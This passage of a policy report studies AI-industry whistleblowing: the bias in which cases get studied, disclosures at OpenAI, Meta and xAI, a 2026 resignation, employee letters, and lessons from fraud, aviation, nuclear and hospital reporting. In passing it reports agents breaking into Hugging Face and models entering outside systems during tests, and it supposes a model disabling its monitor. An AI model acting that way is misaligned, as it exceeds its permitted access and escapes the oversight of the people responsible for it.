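| Poulson | None | End of Dragonfly, after wider protests | None clearly linked | Questions from senators |
| Gebru | None | None clearly linked | New responsible-AI unit | Open letter, questions from Congress |
| Krupski | None | Recall that began with an earlier investigation | None clearly linked | Newspaper investigation |
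| Jones | None | Blocked prompts | None | News coverage, letter to the FTC |

AIWI's case list shows that whistleblowers used internal channels first in only four of the six cases, although its announcement says they did so in all six. The list records Haugen and Kokotajlo as having used only external channels.

A larger problem is the pool from which the cases were chosen. AIWI began with more than 70 that had helped build awareness among whistleblowers in the industry, then selected those closest to AI safety and the frontier companies. Any case that had built awareness had already attracted attention, which counts as impact, so a score of six out of six was almost guaranteed. AIWI also relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their versions, although it invited the whistleblowers to review what it wrote.

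This bias can be large. Suppose 100 insiders report serious problems and 20 of the reports lead to change. If half of the successful reports become famous but only 5 percent of the unsuccessful ones do, anyone who studies only the famous cases will find ten successes and four failures, a success rate of 71 percent instead of the true 20 percent.

Beri and Baker acknowledge the same problem in their 30 cases, which they drew from Wikipedia and a Government Accountability Project list. Their sample contains only reports that succeeded, because reports that achieve nothing often stay private. They tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and stayed silent, but they could not estimate how often reports fail.

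Famous cases may also exaggerate how often companies punish whistleblowers, because dramatic dismissals make news. But fame brings book contracts, donations and job offers that an unknown engineer would not get. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent of their sample and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. At least three of the six whistleblowers AIWI covered founded organisations. An insider can't count on similar opportunities, especially if she plans to remain anonymous.

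### What today's support took from these cases

Free support for technology whistleblowers predates most of these disclosures, since Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network both started in 2017, but the cases showed what that support needs to include. Haugen and Zatko both had lawyers and had filed with the government before the public knew their names, and support organisations now advise AI insiders to do much the same. Haugen's team also hired a public-relations firm, which helped protect the privacy of her old social media accounts. Psst and The Signals Network now pay for similar help.

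Money for whistleblowers used to come mostly from emergency appeals. Whistleblower Aid first asked the public for $10,000 for Haugen and soon raised the target to $50,000. That works for someone who has just appeared on national television, but Krupski's page had raised only about 30,000 kroner (less than £2,500) of the 100,000 he wanted. A standing defence fund can help people whose cases never attract as much attention as Haugen's, if it has enough money.

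The cases also suggest that allies help. Kate Kenny, who wrote *Regulators of Last Resort*, a book on whistleblowers at Facebook, Theranos and elsewhere, observes in a GIJN article that insiders who succeed often have partners who spread their message and help shield them from retaliation. Unsuccessful whistleblowers may have had allies too, so this does not prove that allies cause success. But Google could not easily dismiss 1,400 protesting employees. Psst's Safe, which matches people with similar concerns at the same company, is meant to give insiders some of that protection without a public protest.

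Former whistleblowers now help run the support system. Tyler Shultz, who exposed false claims about blood tests at Theranos, sits on The Signals Network's advisory board. Ifeoma Ozoma, who accused Pinterest of discrimination in 2020, created the Tech Worker Handbook. She also helped develop California's Silenced No More Act, which the governor signed in October 2021, about 16 months after she spoke out. Her direct role in the bill makes the link between a whistleblower and a new law much clearer than in Haugen's case.

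## What disclosures from AI companies have changed

Insiders at frontier AI companies disclosed a great deal in 2025 and 2026, but mostly to journalists or on social media, where American law gives them little protection. To judge what a disclosure achieved, it helps to ask whether the insider used a formal channel, whether a lawyer helped, whether the company changed what it does, and whether it would have changed anyway. Outsiders can rarely be sure about the last question, although the order of events often rules out some explanations.

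### Sixteen anonymous cases

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* collects cases in which people spoke to the press without giving their names. AIWI tracked 30 such cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and published the 16 it considered relevant to AI safety. Seven of the published cases concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, although AIWI's own summary counts six for OpenAI and five for xAI. These numbers partly reflect how closely journalists follow each company, so Google's absence from the list is not good evidence that its staff have no concerns.

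AIWI interprets "AI safety" broadly. One case is about delays to Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, and another is about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics. Some sources worked outside the AI companies, including a former Pentagon contracting official who described how xAI won a $200 million military contract.

AIWI lists consequences for every case, but most are news coverage, investigations or letters from politicians. It reports that a company changed a safety rule in only one case, which concerned Meta's rules for chatbots. Some of the other consequences probably did not result from the disclosures. AIWI notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after a February 2026 Washington Post article described the company's neglect of safety. But French prosecutors had been investigating Musk's social network X since 2025, and police usually need more than a few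 days to prepare a raid.

Some workers who went to the press could also have gone to the police. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about user requests for child sexual abuse material, which Grok had sometimes produced. In 2024, xAI sent no reports of such material to the national centre that collects them, while other companies sent 67,000 related to AI. Federal law requires online services to report this material when they find it, so an employee who told the police would probably have had protection under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute.

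AIWI's entries mention no legal help for any of the anonymous sources, though a source with a lawyer would have little reason to reveal it. Advice would have been useful, because companies search for leakers, sometimes with AI tools that compare news articles with internal messages.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Testers said they had once discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month testing period, so a test lasting a few days would probably have missed them. OpenAI had also tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released, so late changes in training could have introduced dangers that nobody checked for.

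METR corroborated the account. According to AIWI, the article led to congressional scrutiny and affected the debate about OpenAI's safety framework. AIWI does not report that OpenAI lengthened its tests.

Longer tests delay releases, and the article did not reduce the competition that had made OpenAI hurry. The testers also had little to report to the authorities, because no American law in April 2025 specified how long OpenAI had to test. Under SB 53, a tester could now report a shortened evaluation to the California Attorney General with legal protection, but only if the company had promised a longer one in its framework.

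### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published details of a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The document also allowed chatbots to give false medical information if they added a disclaimer. AIWI describes the source as an anonymous Meta employee.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. After the article, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, a Senate investigation and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry began, and Meta overhauled its rules for teenagers' use of chatbots.

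The disclosure very probably caused the first revision. Meta's legal and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had all approved the rules, and the company removed the passages on romance with children only after Reuters asked about them. The attorneys general and senators probably contributed to the later overhaul, but they were reacting to the same article.

Meta could easily delete a few sentences that no executive could have defended in public. The source had also provided the text, so Meta could not dispute what its rules allowed. OpenAI's testers described a practice that was difficult to change and harder for readers to judge.

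### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X under his own name. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, and had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

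Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he left, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. He published no documents. Both supporters and critics called him a whistleblower, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the word because he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

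He did not make a protected disclosure. He addressed the public and did not describe a particular violation or model. He decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. News reports do not mention a lawyer.

An earlier disclosure made Coxon's easier. He still owns OpenAI shares, and under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, he could have lost vested shares for criticising the company. Without those terms, he was free to criticise both of his former employers and keep his OpenAI shares.

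Several people who still worked at AI companies then spoke openly too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. A senior researcher who had stayed was harder to dismiss than a former employee of four months.

Coxon is unsure how much he achieved by leaving. In November he told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*).

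### Letters from employees

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and by August 2 it had 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

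The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz thought so many people could sign it because they only had to agree that the world should prepare (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so it was only partly a message from staff to their bosses. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it (CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter immediately, which was easy for them because it asked the government to act.

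In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse any Pentagon contract that would use Google's AI for classified work. Andrias points out in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that Google employees had won a similar fight in 2018, when the company decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which analysed drone footage. After the 2026 letter, UK staff of Google DeepMind decided to unionise, partly because they were worried about the company supplying AI to militaries.

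A newer group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced it two days after Coxon resigned and encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage (The Irish Times). The group has no publicly known results so far.

### Why chief executives called for a slowdown

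Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed. It would be easy to conclude that one resignation had changed the industry's mind, but much had happened before it:

- **June:** Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.
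- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.
- **July 28:** Employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. The same day, Altman said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".
- **July 30:** Anthropic reported that its own models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. It had found these cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs.
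- **September 8:** Coxon resigned. Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.
- **September 12:** Amodei published his essay.

The breach of Hugging Face was probably the most important cause. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Altman linked it to pacing in July. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the breach and the growing use of AI to build better AI. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that he never mentioned Coxon. That omission proves little, since a chief executive has reasons not to credit a departing critic, but Coxon himself wrote that the attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. The public learned of the attack from OpenAI, not from a whistleblower.

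Commercial interests may have helped too. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* suggests that leading Western companies may want rules that would keep out cheaper Chinese models, though it calls this speculation. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that the US could slow down without losing its lead.

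Coxon probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its content. His posts gave Amodei a large audience that was already worried, and they gave employees an opportunity to press their executives for a pause. Without him, a similar essay would probably have appeared later and attracted less attention.

The calls led to one clear change. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Altman promised the same in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Both companies have since made such agreements. OpenAI had already opened its records of the breach to outsiders, so it was moving in this direction before Coxon spoke.

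Evaluators can watch a company but do not slow it down. Amodei made a slowdown conditional on other companies, an exemption from competition law and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. President Trump rejected the idea, and Chinese officials called the warnings "fearmongering". The most concrete slowdown came from the breach, after which OpenAI paused training of its largest planned model, according to smartmania.cz's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*.

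### How strong is the record of staff pressure?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls the record of holding AI companies to account "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort by journalists, outside experts, campaigners, and employees who object or resign. He thinks their pressure works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because executives fear losing staff who come to see their employer as the villain. He expects this pressure to matter more as AI advances faster than governments can legislate.

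There is good evidence that elite researchers have leverage. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that they are so scarce that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. After researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI disputes that explanation and says its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI.

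Wiblin's own example from late 2026 is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, the court's order would have expired after 45 days, and states would have lost many of their own powers over AI. After the text leaked, critics attacked it online. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. But Wiblin's main objection was that states could not stop a model themselves, and he says Anthropic had not offered to change that.

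The table applies the four questions to these disclosures and protests. Where an entry is "None known", there may still have been legal advice or internal complaints, since people seldom publicise either.

| | Formal channel | Legal help | What the company changed | Would it have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests | None known | None known | No known change to testing | Does not apply |
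| Meta's chatbot rules | None known | None known | Removed the passages, then overhauled its rules for teenagers | Probably not |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No, a public appeal to the government | None known | Endorsed the request | Probably, since Anthropic had made a similar proposal in June |
| Coxon's resignation | None known | None known | Brought in outside evaluators | Probably, but later |
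| Criticism of OpenAI's politics | None known, but much internal debate | None known | Cancelled a donation, backed two state bills | Unclear |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | None known | None known | Promised to rewrite part of it | Probably not so soon |

Companies mostly made easy concessions, such as editing a document, cancelling a donation or endorsing a bill. Accepting outside evaluators is a more serious concession, because they can publish unwelcome findings. None of these disclosures is known to have made a company test a model for longer or keep one off the market.

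The companies' formal commitments weakened during the same period. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All sixteen anonymous cases came before this finding, although the commitments might have weakened further without them. Pressure inside one company may not be enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

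Wiblin is therefore right that pressure changes companies' lobbying and written rules, but he has less evidence that it changes how they develop and test models. His argument also depends on employees being willing to speak, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made their colleagues more cautious.

### Has a protected report made a model safer?

Neither AIWI's collection nor the coverage of the 2026 protests includes a case where a legally protected report to an authority changed a frontier model's safety measures. The closest case is Shane Jones's at Microsoft, but CNBC's coverage probably had more effect than his letter to the Federal Trade Commission.

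Such cases may be rare because SB 53 and the EU's protection for reports about the AI Act took effect only in 2026. An employee who saw a problem in 2025 often had no public authority to report it to.

Reports to authorities could also have succeeded without the public knowing. Suppose an engineer tells the California Attorney General that her company has skipped a test promised in its framework, an official phones the company, and the company runs the test before releasing the model. The engineer wants to stay anonymous, the company has no reason to publicize its mistake, and SB 53 exempts her report from public records requests. A leak to a newspaper is visible even if it achieves nothing, so a comparison based on public cases will make leaking to the press look more effective than reporting to the authorities.

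The California Attorney General's annual summaries could correct some of this bias if they also record how often a company fixed the problem after a report.

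## What research in other industries shows

Too few disclosures from frontier AI companies are on record to measure their average effect. Most quantitative research on whistleblowing covers financial fraud, because thousands of fraud cases are on file. A smaller body of evidence covers safety in aviation, nuclear power and hospitals.

### How much wrongdoing employees reveal

Ganz and Koch, in their guide for lawmakers, write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. These numbers match a survey in the 2016 *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. In that survey, tips uncovered 39.1 percent of frauds and internal audits uncovered 16.5 percent. But only 51.5 percent of the tips came from employees. Most of the others came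 from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Employees therefore revealed about 20 percent of the frauds, or somewhat more if some of the anonymous tips were theirs. The survey also did not test whether legal protection had encouraged anyone to speak.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition, gives similar results, based on 2,402 cases that investigators described. Tips revealed 43 percent of the cases, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees, so employee tips revealed about 24 percent of all cases. Internal audits found 15 percent. Employees still revealed more cases than auditors, but by a much smaller margin than the advocates' figures suggest.

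ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025. The survey therefore leaves out undiscovered frauds and unresolved accusations. It also covers only frauds against the investigators' clients or employers, such as theft by a clerk. The median loss was $104,000. Managers usually want to hear about theft from the company, but they may be much less pleased to hear that the company is deceiving the public.

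In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at American companies, including Enron and WorldCom. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case and found that employees had exposed the fraud in 17 percent of cases, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent).

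| | Dyck and colleagues | ACFE, 2016 | ACFE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who committed the fraud | Mostly the company's own management | People stealing from or deceiving their employer | The same |
| Cases | 216 | 2,410 | 2,402 |
| Revealed by employees | 17% | About 20% | About 24% |
| Revealed by auditors | 10% | 16.5% (internal audit) | 15% (internal audit) |

The 17 percent figure may be too low, because a journalist or investor who exposed a fraud may have had a secret tip from an employee. The researchers also credited only whoever started the scandal. They attributed the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the Enron whistleblower.

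The study by Dyck and colleagues is the better guide to AI, because an insider at an AI company usually reports something the company itself is doing. Employees might reveal a larger share of the wrongdoing at AI companies than they did in the fraud cases, because an outsider can find accounting fraud by reading published accounts closely but cannot read the test logs of an unreleased model. In the fraud cases, people with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to reveal the wrongdoing than people who relied on public information. This advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the most expensive frauds, probably because outsiders search harder when more money is at stake.

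AIWI also cites a 2007 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which whistleblowers detected 43 percent of frauds at private corporations and professional auditors detected 19 percent. All these surveys cover only frauds that were discovered, so they cannot show what share of all wrongdoing employees report.

### Whether companies behave better afterwards

Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* tested whether whistleblowing changes a company's later conduct. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, Wilde used Labor Department records from 2003 to 2010 to identify 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation for whistleblowing. He compared their accounts with those of similar companies that had no such complaints. After the complaint, the accused companies misreported their finances less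 and avoided tax less aggressively than the others. The difference lasted at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that managers see a complaint as a warning that the SEC or another agency may look at them more closely. If so, a complaint can improve a company even if the employee loses her case. But employees may complain when a company's accounting is most aggressive, in which case some companies would have become more cautious anyway. The sample also omits whistleblowers who suffered no retaliation or never complained about it.

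The economists Niels Johannesen and Tim Stolper found a wider deterrent effect in banking. In early 2008 it became public that a former employee of LGT, a bank in Liechtenstein, had sold customer data to the German authorities, who used it to pursue tax evaders. Customers then withdrew deposits from tax havens generally, and share prices fell at banks known for helping people evade tax. Because these reactions followed a single sudden event and spread to banks where no leak had occurred, they are stronger causal evidence than Wilde's comparison. However, the employee had taken the data illegally, so the defence funds for AI insiders would not support a similar leak.

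In both studies, the people who changed their behaviour faced a possible penalty. A company that can legally release a poorly tested model has less reason to worry about the next whistleblower, apart from the publicity.

### Hotlines and internal reports

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million internal reports from American public companies, using data from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. Companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines in later years. Companies with one standard deviation more use (a typical difference between companies) had about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20 percent less in settlements over three years.

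Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports tended to face fewer lawsuits. This suggests that employees at those companies trust the system and that managers fix problems early, rather than that more wrongdoing occurs there. The hotlines did not necessarily cause the difference, because a well-run company may have both a trusted hotline and fewer lawsuits. Most internal reports also concern ordinary matters such as harassment or misuse of expenses. The safest lesson for AI companies is that a low number of reports is not evidence of safety.

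ACFE's comparison supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. In its 2026 survey, frauds at organisations with formal reporting mechanisms lasted a median of 11 months and cost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 elsewhere. But organisations with hotlines also differ in other ways. In 2016, 74 percent of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 26 percent of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also much more likely to have internal auditors. A review of the economics of whistleblowing by IZA World of Labor concludes that internal procedures reduce the risk of fraud, but that moral reluctance and fear of retaliation keep employees from using them.

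A hotline also needs a way for reports to bypass the people they may implicate. When the suspects in ACFE's 2016 survey were executives, whistleblowers most often went to the board or its audit committee (22 percent) or to law enforcement or a regulator (20 percent). Across all suspects, each of these received only about 7 percent of reports. This supports the proposal to send reports about catastrophic risk to an independent director as well as to management.

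### Paying for information

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested whether financial rewards lead to more whistleblowing. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from fraud, and federal appeals courts have sometimes made rulings that raised or lowered whistleblowers' prospects under the Act in their own regions. The researchers compared lawsuits before and after such rulings and found that stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated the cases for longer, and joined and settled a larger share of them. Those shares should have fallen if money had mainly attracted baseless claims.

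Dyck and colleagues found a similar pattern. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other industry characteristics. In their sample, successful whistleblowers under the act received an average of $46.7 million. That figure comes from some of the largest frauds in the country, so AIWI's average of about $140,000 is a better guide to what an ordinary claimant receives.

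Few whistleblowers report only for money. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87 percent of the 30 famous cases they studied and a financial one in 27 percent. However, only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, possibly above the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, because people at leading AI companies may be giving up lucrative careers. They acknowledge that experiments have had mixed results on whether money weakens moral motives.

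The SEC's programme also shows how hard it is to process the tips that rewards attract. In fiscal year 2024, it received about 24,980 tips and paid a total of about $255 million to 47 people. That is about one award for every 530 tips, but this understates a serious whistleblower's chances, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Excluding those tips, the ratio was about one in 230. Both ratios are rough, because awards usually concern tips from earlier years. In fiscal 2025, the total paid fell to $60 million, although almost the same number of people received awards.

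Critics cited by Beri and Baker consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people far too small for this work. *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* objects to the programme on principle, comparing it to tax farming, in which a state licenses private contractors to collect taxes and the contractors abuse taxpayers for short-term profit. It warns that people who make a business of tips could use AI to make the problem worse. The False Claims Act research suggests that rewards can improve enforcement despite this risk, but an agency that cannot tell good tips from bad ones would gain much less from offering rewards.

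### What happens to people who complain of retaliation

The law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions on retaliation complaints from the first three years of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5 percent of those that went to a hearing. Many lost on legal technicalities before anyone decided whether the employer had retaliated, for example because the department held that the act did not cover their employer or their report.

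These decisions are about 20 years old, and they understate what complainants obtain, since many more settle than win. But formal wins have remained rare. The process is also slow. Investigators are supposed to finish a Sarbanes-Oxley case within 60 days, but in 2020 the department's inspector general found that the average whistleblower investigation took about nine months. A hearing and appeals can add years. An engineer on a work visa who found no new sponsor would have to leave the country long before the average investigation ended.

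Dyck and colleagues found that in 82 percent of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that they were fired, were forced to resign or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The researchers could not verify every allegation. Many whistleblowers told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". In 45 percent of all employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous and may have suffered less.

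*A Public Calling for Private Employees*, a law review article, says that whistleblowers who go public routinely ruin their careers because protections are weak, though they fare better in the few areas where protections are strong. It also cites a study of 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies for fraud, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. The sample is small, and people with the worst experiences may have been either the most or the least willing to talk. The study does show that even people who could expect a large reward suffered serious personal harm.

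Dyck and colleagues also found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections led employees to reveal more frauds, which suggests that a new statute may not change behaviour by itself. In contrast, auditors' share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent after a new professional standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The sample ended in 2004, so employees had little time to learn about their new rights. Another plausible explanation, based on Moberly's figures, is that the protections rarely succeeded and so gave cautious employees little reason to take the risk.

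### When reports concern safety

**Aviation.** In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

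The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to encourage pilots and others to report hazards and mistakes. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA's staff remove names from the reports and alert whoever can fix the hazard, such as an airport or a manufacturer. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

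The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year and has led to many corrections of charts, procedures and equipment. Nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented, because there is no comparable aviation system without such reporting to measure it against. The number of reports is also hard to interpret because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports about a hazard may mean that the hazard has grown or only that more people are reporting it.

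**Nuclear power.** George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, found in 1992 that the plant was moving hot fuel into its storage pool sooner than its licence allowed. He spent well over a year trying to get managers to correct this, then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Some NRC staff had known about the practice for years. Time magazine put the case on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down.

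The NRC then refused to let them restart until the owner had corrected a long list of faults. It also ordered the owner to hire independent overseers to check how managers treated employees who raised concerns. Every day of closure cost the owner money, so it had a strong reason to make the repairs quickly. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999; the third never did. Galatis's report contributed to this outcome, as did the many other problems inspectors found and press coverage that embarrassed the regulator.

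**Hospitals.** Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, began raising concerns around 1990 that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. The hospital did not stop the most dangerous operations until 1995. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. Researchers who compared hospital records found that the death rate for open-heart surgery on babies under one at Bristol fell from 29 percent in the early 1990s to 3 percent about a decade later, while the rate elsewhere in England fell from 12 to 4 percent. General progress in medicine therefore explains only part of Bristol's improvement, and a new surgeon and better organisation probably explain much of the rest.

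Most hospital reports have far less effect, and many harmful events go unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff often did not realise that they should report an event. Few of the reports led to changes in policy.

**Boeing.** John Barnett, whose case is one of the 30 that Beri and Baker studied, was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that assembles the 787 airliner. He told the authorities that workers had lost track of defective parts, which might have ended up in aircraft. In 2017 FAA inspectors confirmed that dozens of such parts were missing and required Boeing to correct the problem. His retaliation complaint, filed the same year, was still unresolved when he died in March 2024.

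Employees had been warning about conditions in Boeing's factories for years, but the FAA imposed its strictest limit on the company, a cap on 737 Max production, only after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024. This highly visible accident led to more action within a few weeks than most of those warnings had.

The reports that led to repairs contained facts that someone else could check. Inspectors could count Barnett's missing parts, and statisticians could compare Bristol's death rates with those of other hospitals. But checkable facts were not enough, since Bristol's managers had access to the figures for years. Repairs came quickly when a regulator could stop the work, as at Millstone, or when fixing the problem was cheap and threatened nobody's reputation, as when a pilot reports an unclear chart to NASA.

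### What carries over to AI

The finding that employees see what auditors and regulators miss probably applies even more strongly to AI, for the reasons already given. It is less certain that officials could use what employees tell them. A fraud investigator can usually establish eventually whether money is missing, but if an engineer warns that a model might help someone build a weapon and nothing happens for three years, nobody will know whether she was wrong or the company was lucky.

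This makes false alarms a bigger problem than in fraud. Beri and Baker point out that false tips do little harm if officials reject them, but companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect penalties whether or not they comply. Officials without technical expertise are more likely to penalize a company over a false tip or ignore a correct warning. Ganz and Koch's demand that agencies have ready access to AI expertise is therefore as important as their proposals for stronger protection.

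Rewards like the SEC's would be hard to copy in AI without larger fines. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a reward at the SEC's top rate of 30 percent would be at most $300,000, about half a year's pay for a median engineer at Anthropic. At the same rate, a €600 million fine under the EU's AI Act would yield a reward of €180 million, although the EU pays no such rewards. A flat payment for a verified safety report would suit AI better, because the most valuable reports lead to a repair before there is any damage to fine a company for.

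Aviation's confidential reporting system could be easier to adapt, since it works without proof that anyone broke a rule. A neutral body could collect near misses, such as a model disabling its monitor during a test, and warn every developer. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft. Even with names removed, a report would often reveal the company to its rivals, and sometimes the employee to her manager. Companies would also have to share faults that they now treat as trade secrets.

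The lesson from Millstone is the hardest to apply. California's Attorney General has no clear power to stop a dangerous but lawful release. The outside evaluators at some AI companies resemble the NRC's inspectors at nuclear plants, but the evaluators cannot order a company to stop. The European Commission can, so a well-documented report to its AI Office has the best chance of producing a result like Millstone's.

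Evidence from government employees, who account for 43 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, needs particular caution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that protections are generally stronger in the public sector than in the private companies that build most frontier models.

### A study that could measure the effect

A controlled trial inside several AI companies could answer some of these questions. Researchers would give randomly chosen teams an independent lawyer, a technical adviser bound to confidentiality, and a channel to an independent director. The other teams would keep only the existing arrangements for a year, then receive the same support.

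Outside evaluators would review a random sample of every team's test records and list the safety faults they found, without knowing which teams had the extra support. They would check whether anyone had reported each fault, and whether the company had fixed it within 30 days and before release. Counting reports would not be enough, because more reports could mean more trust or more danger. The review would also reveal faults that nobody reported, which are missing from almost all the fraud research.

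Suppose companies now fix half of such faults within 30 days, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 60 percent. They would need about 390 faults in each group if the faults were unrelated. Faults on the same team tend to have similar outcomes because the same manager handles them, so the researchers might need 50 percent more, or about 585. If each team had 11 faults, they would need 53 teams in each group, or 106 in total. Few companies have that many suitable teams, so several companies would have to take part.

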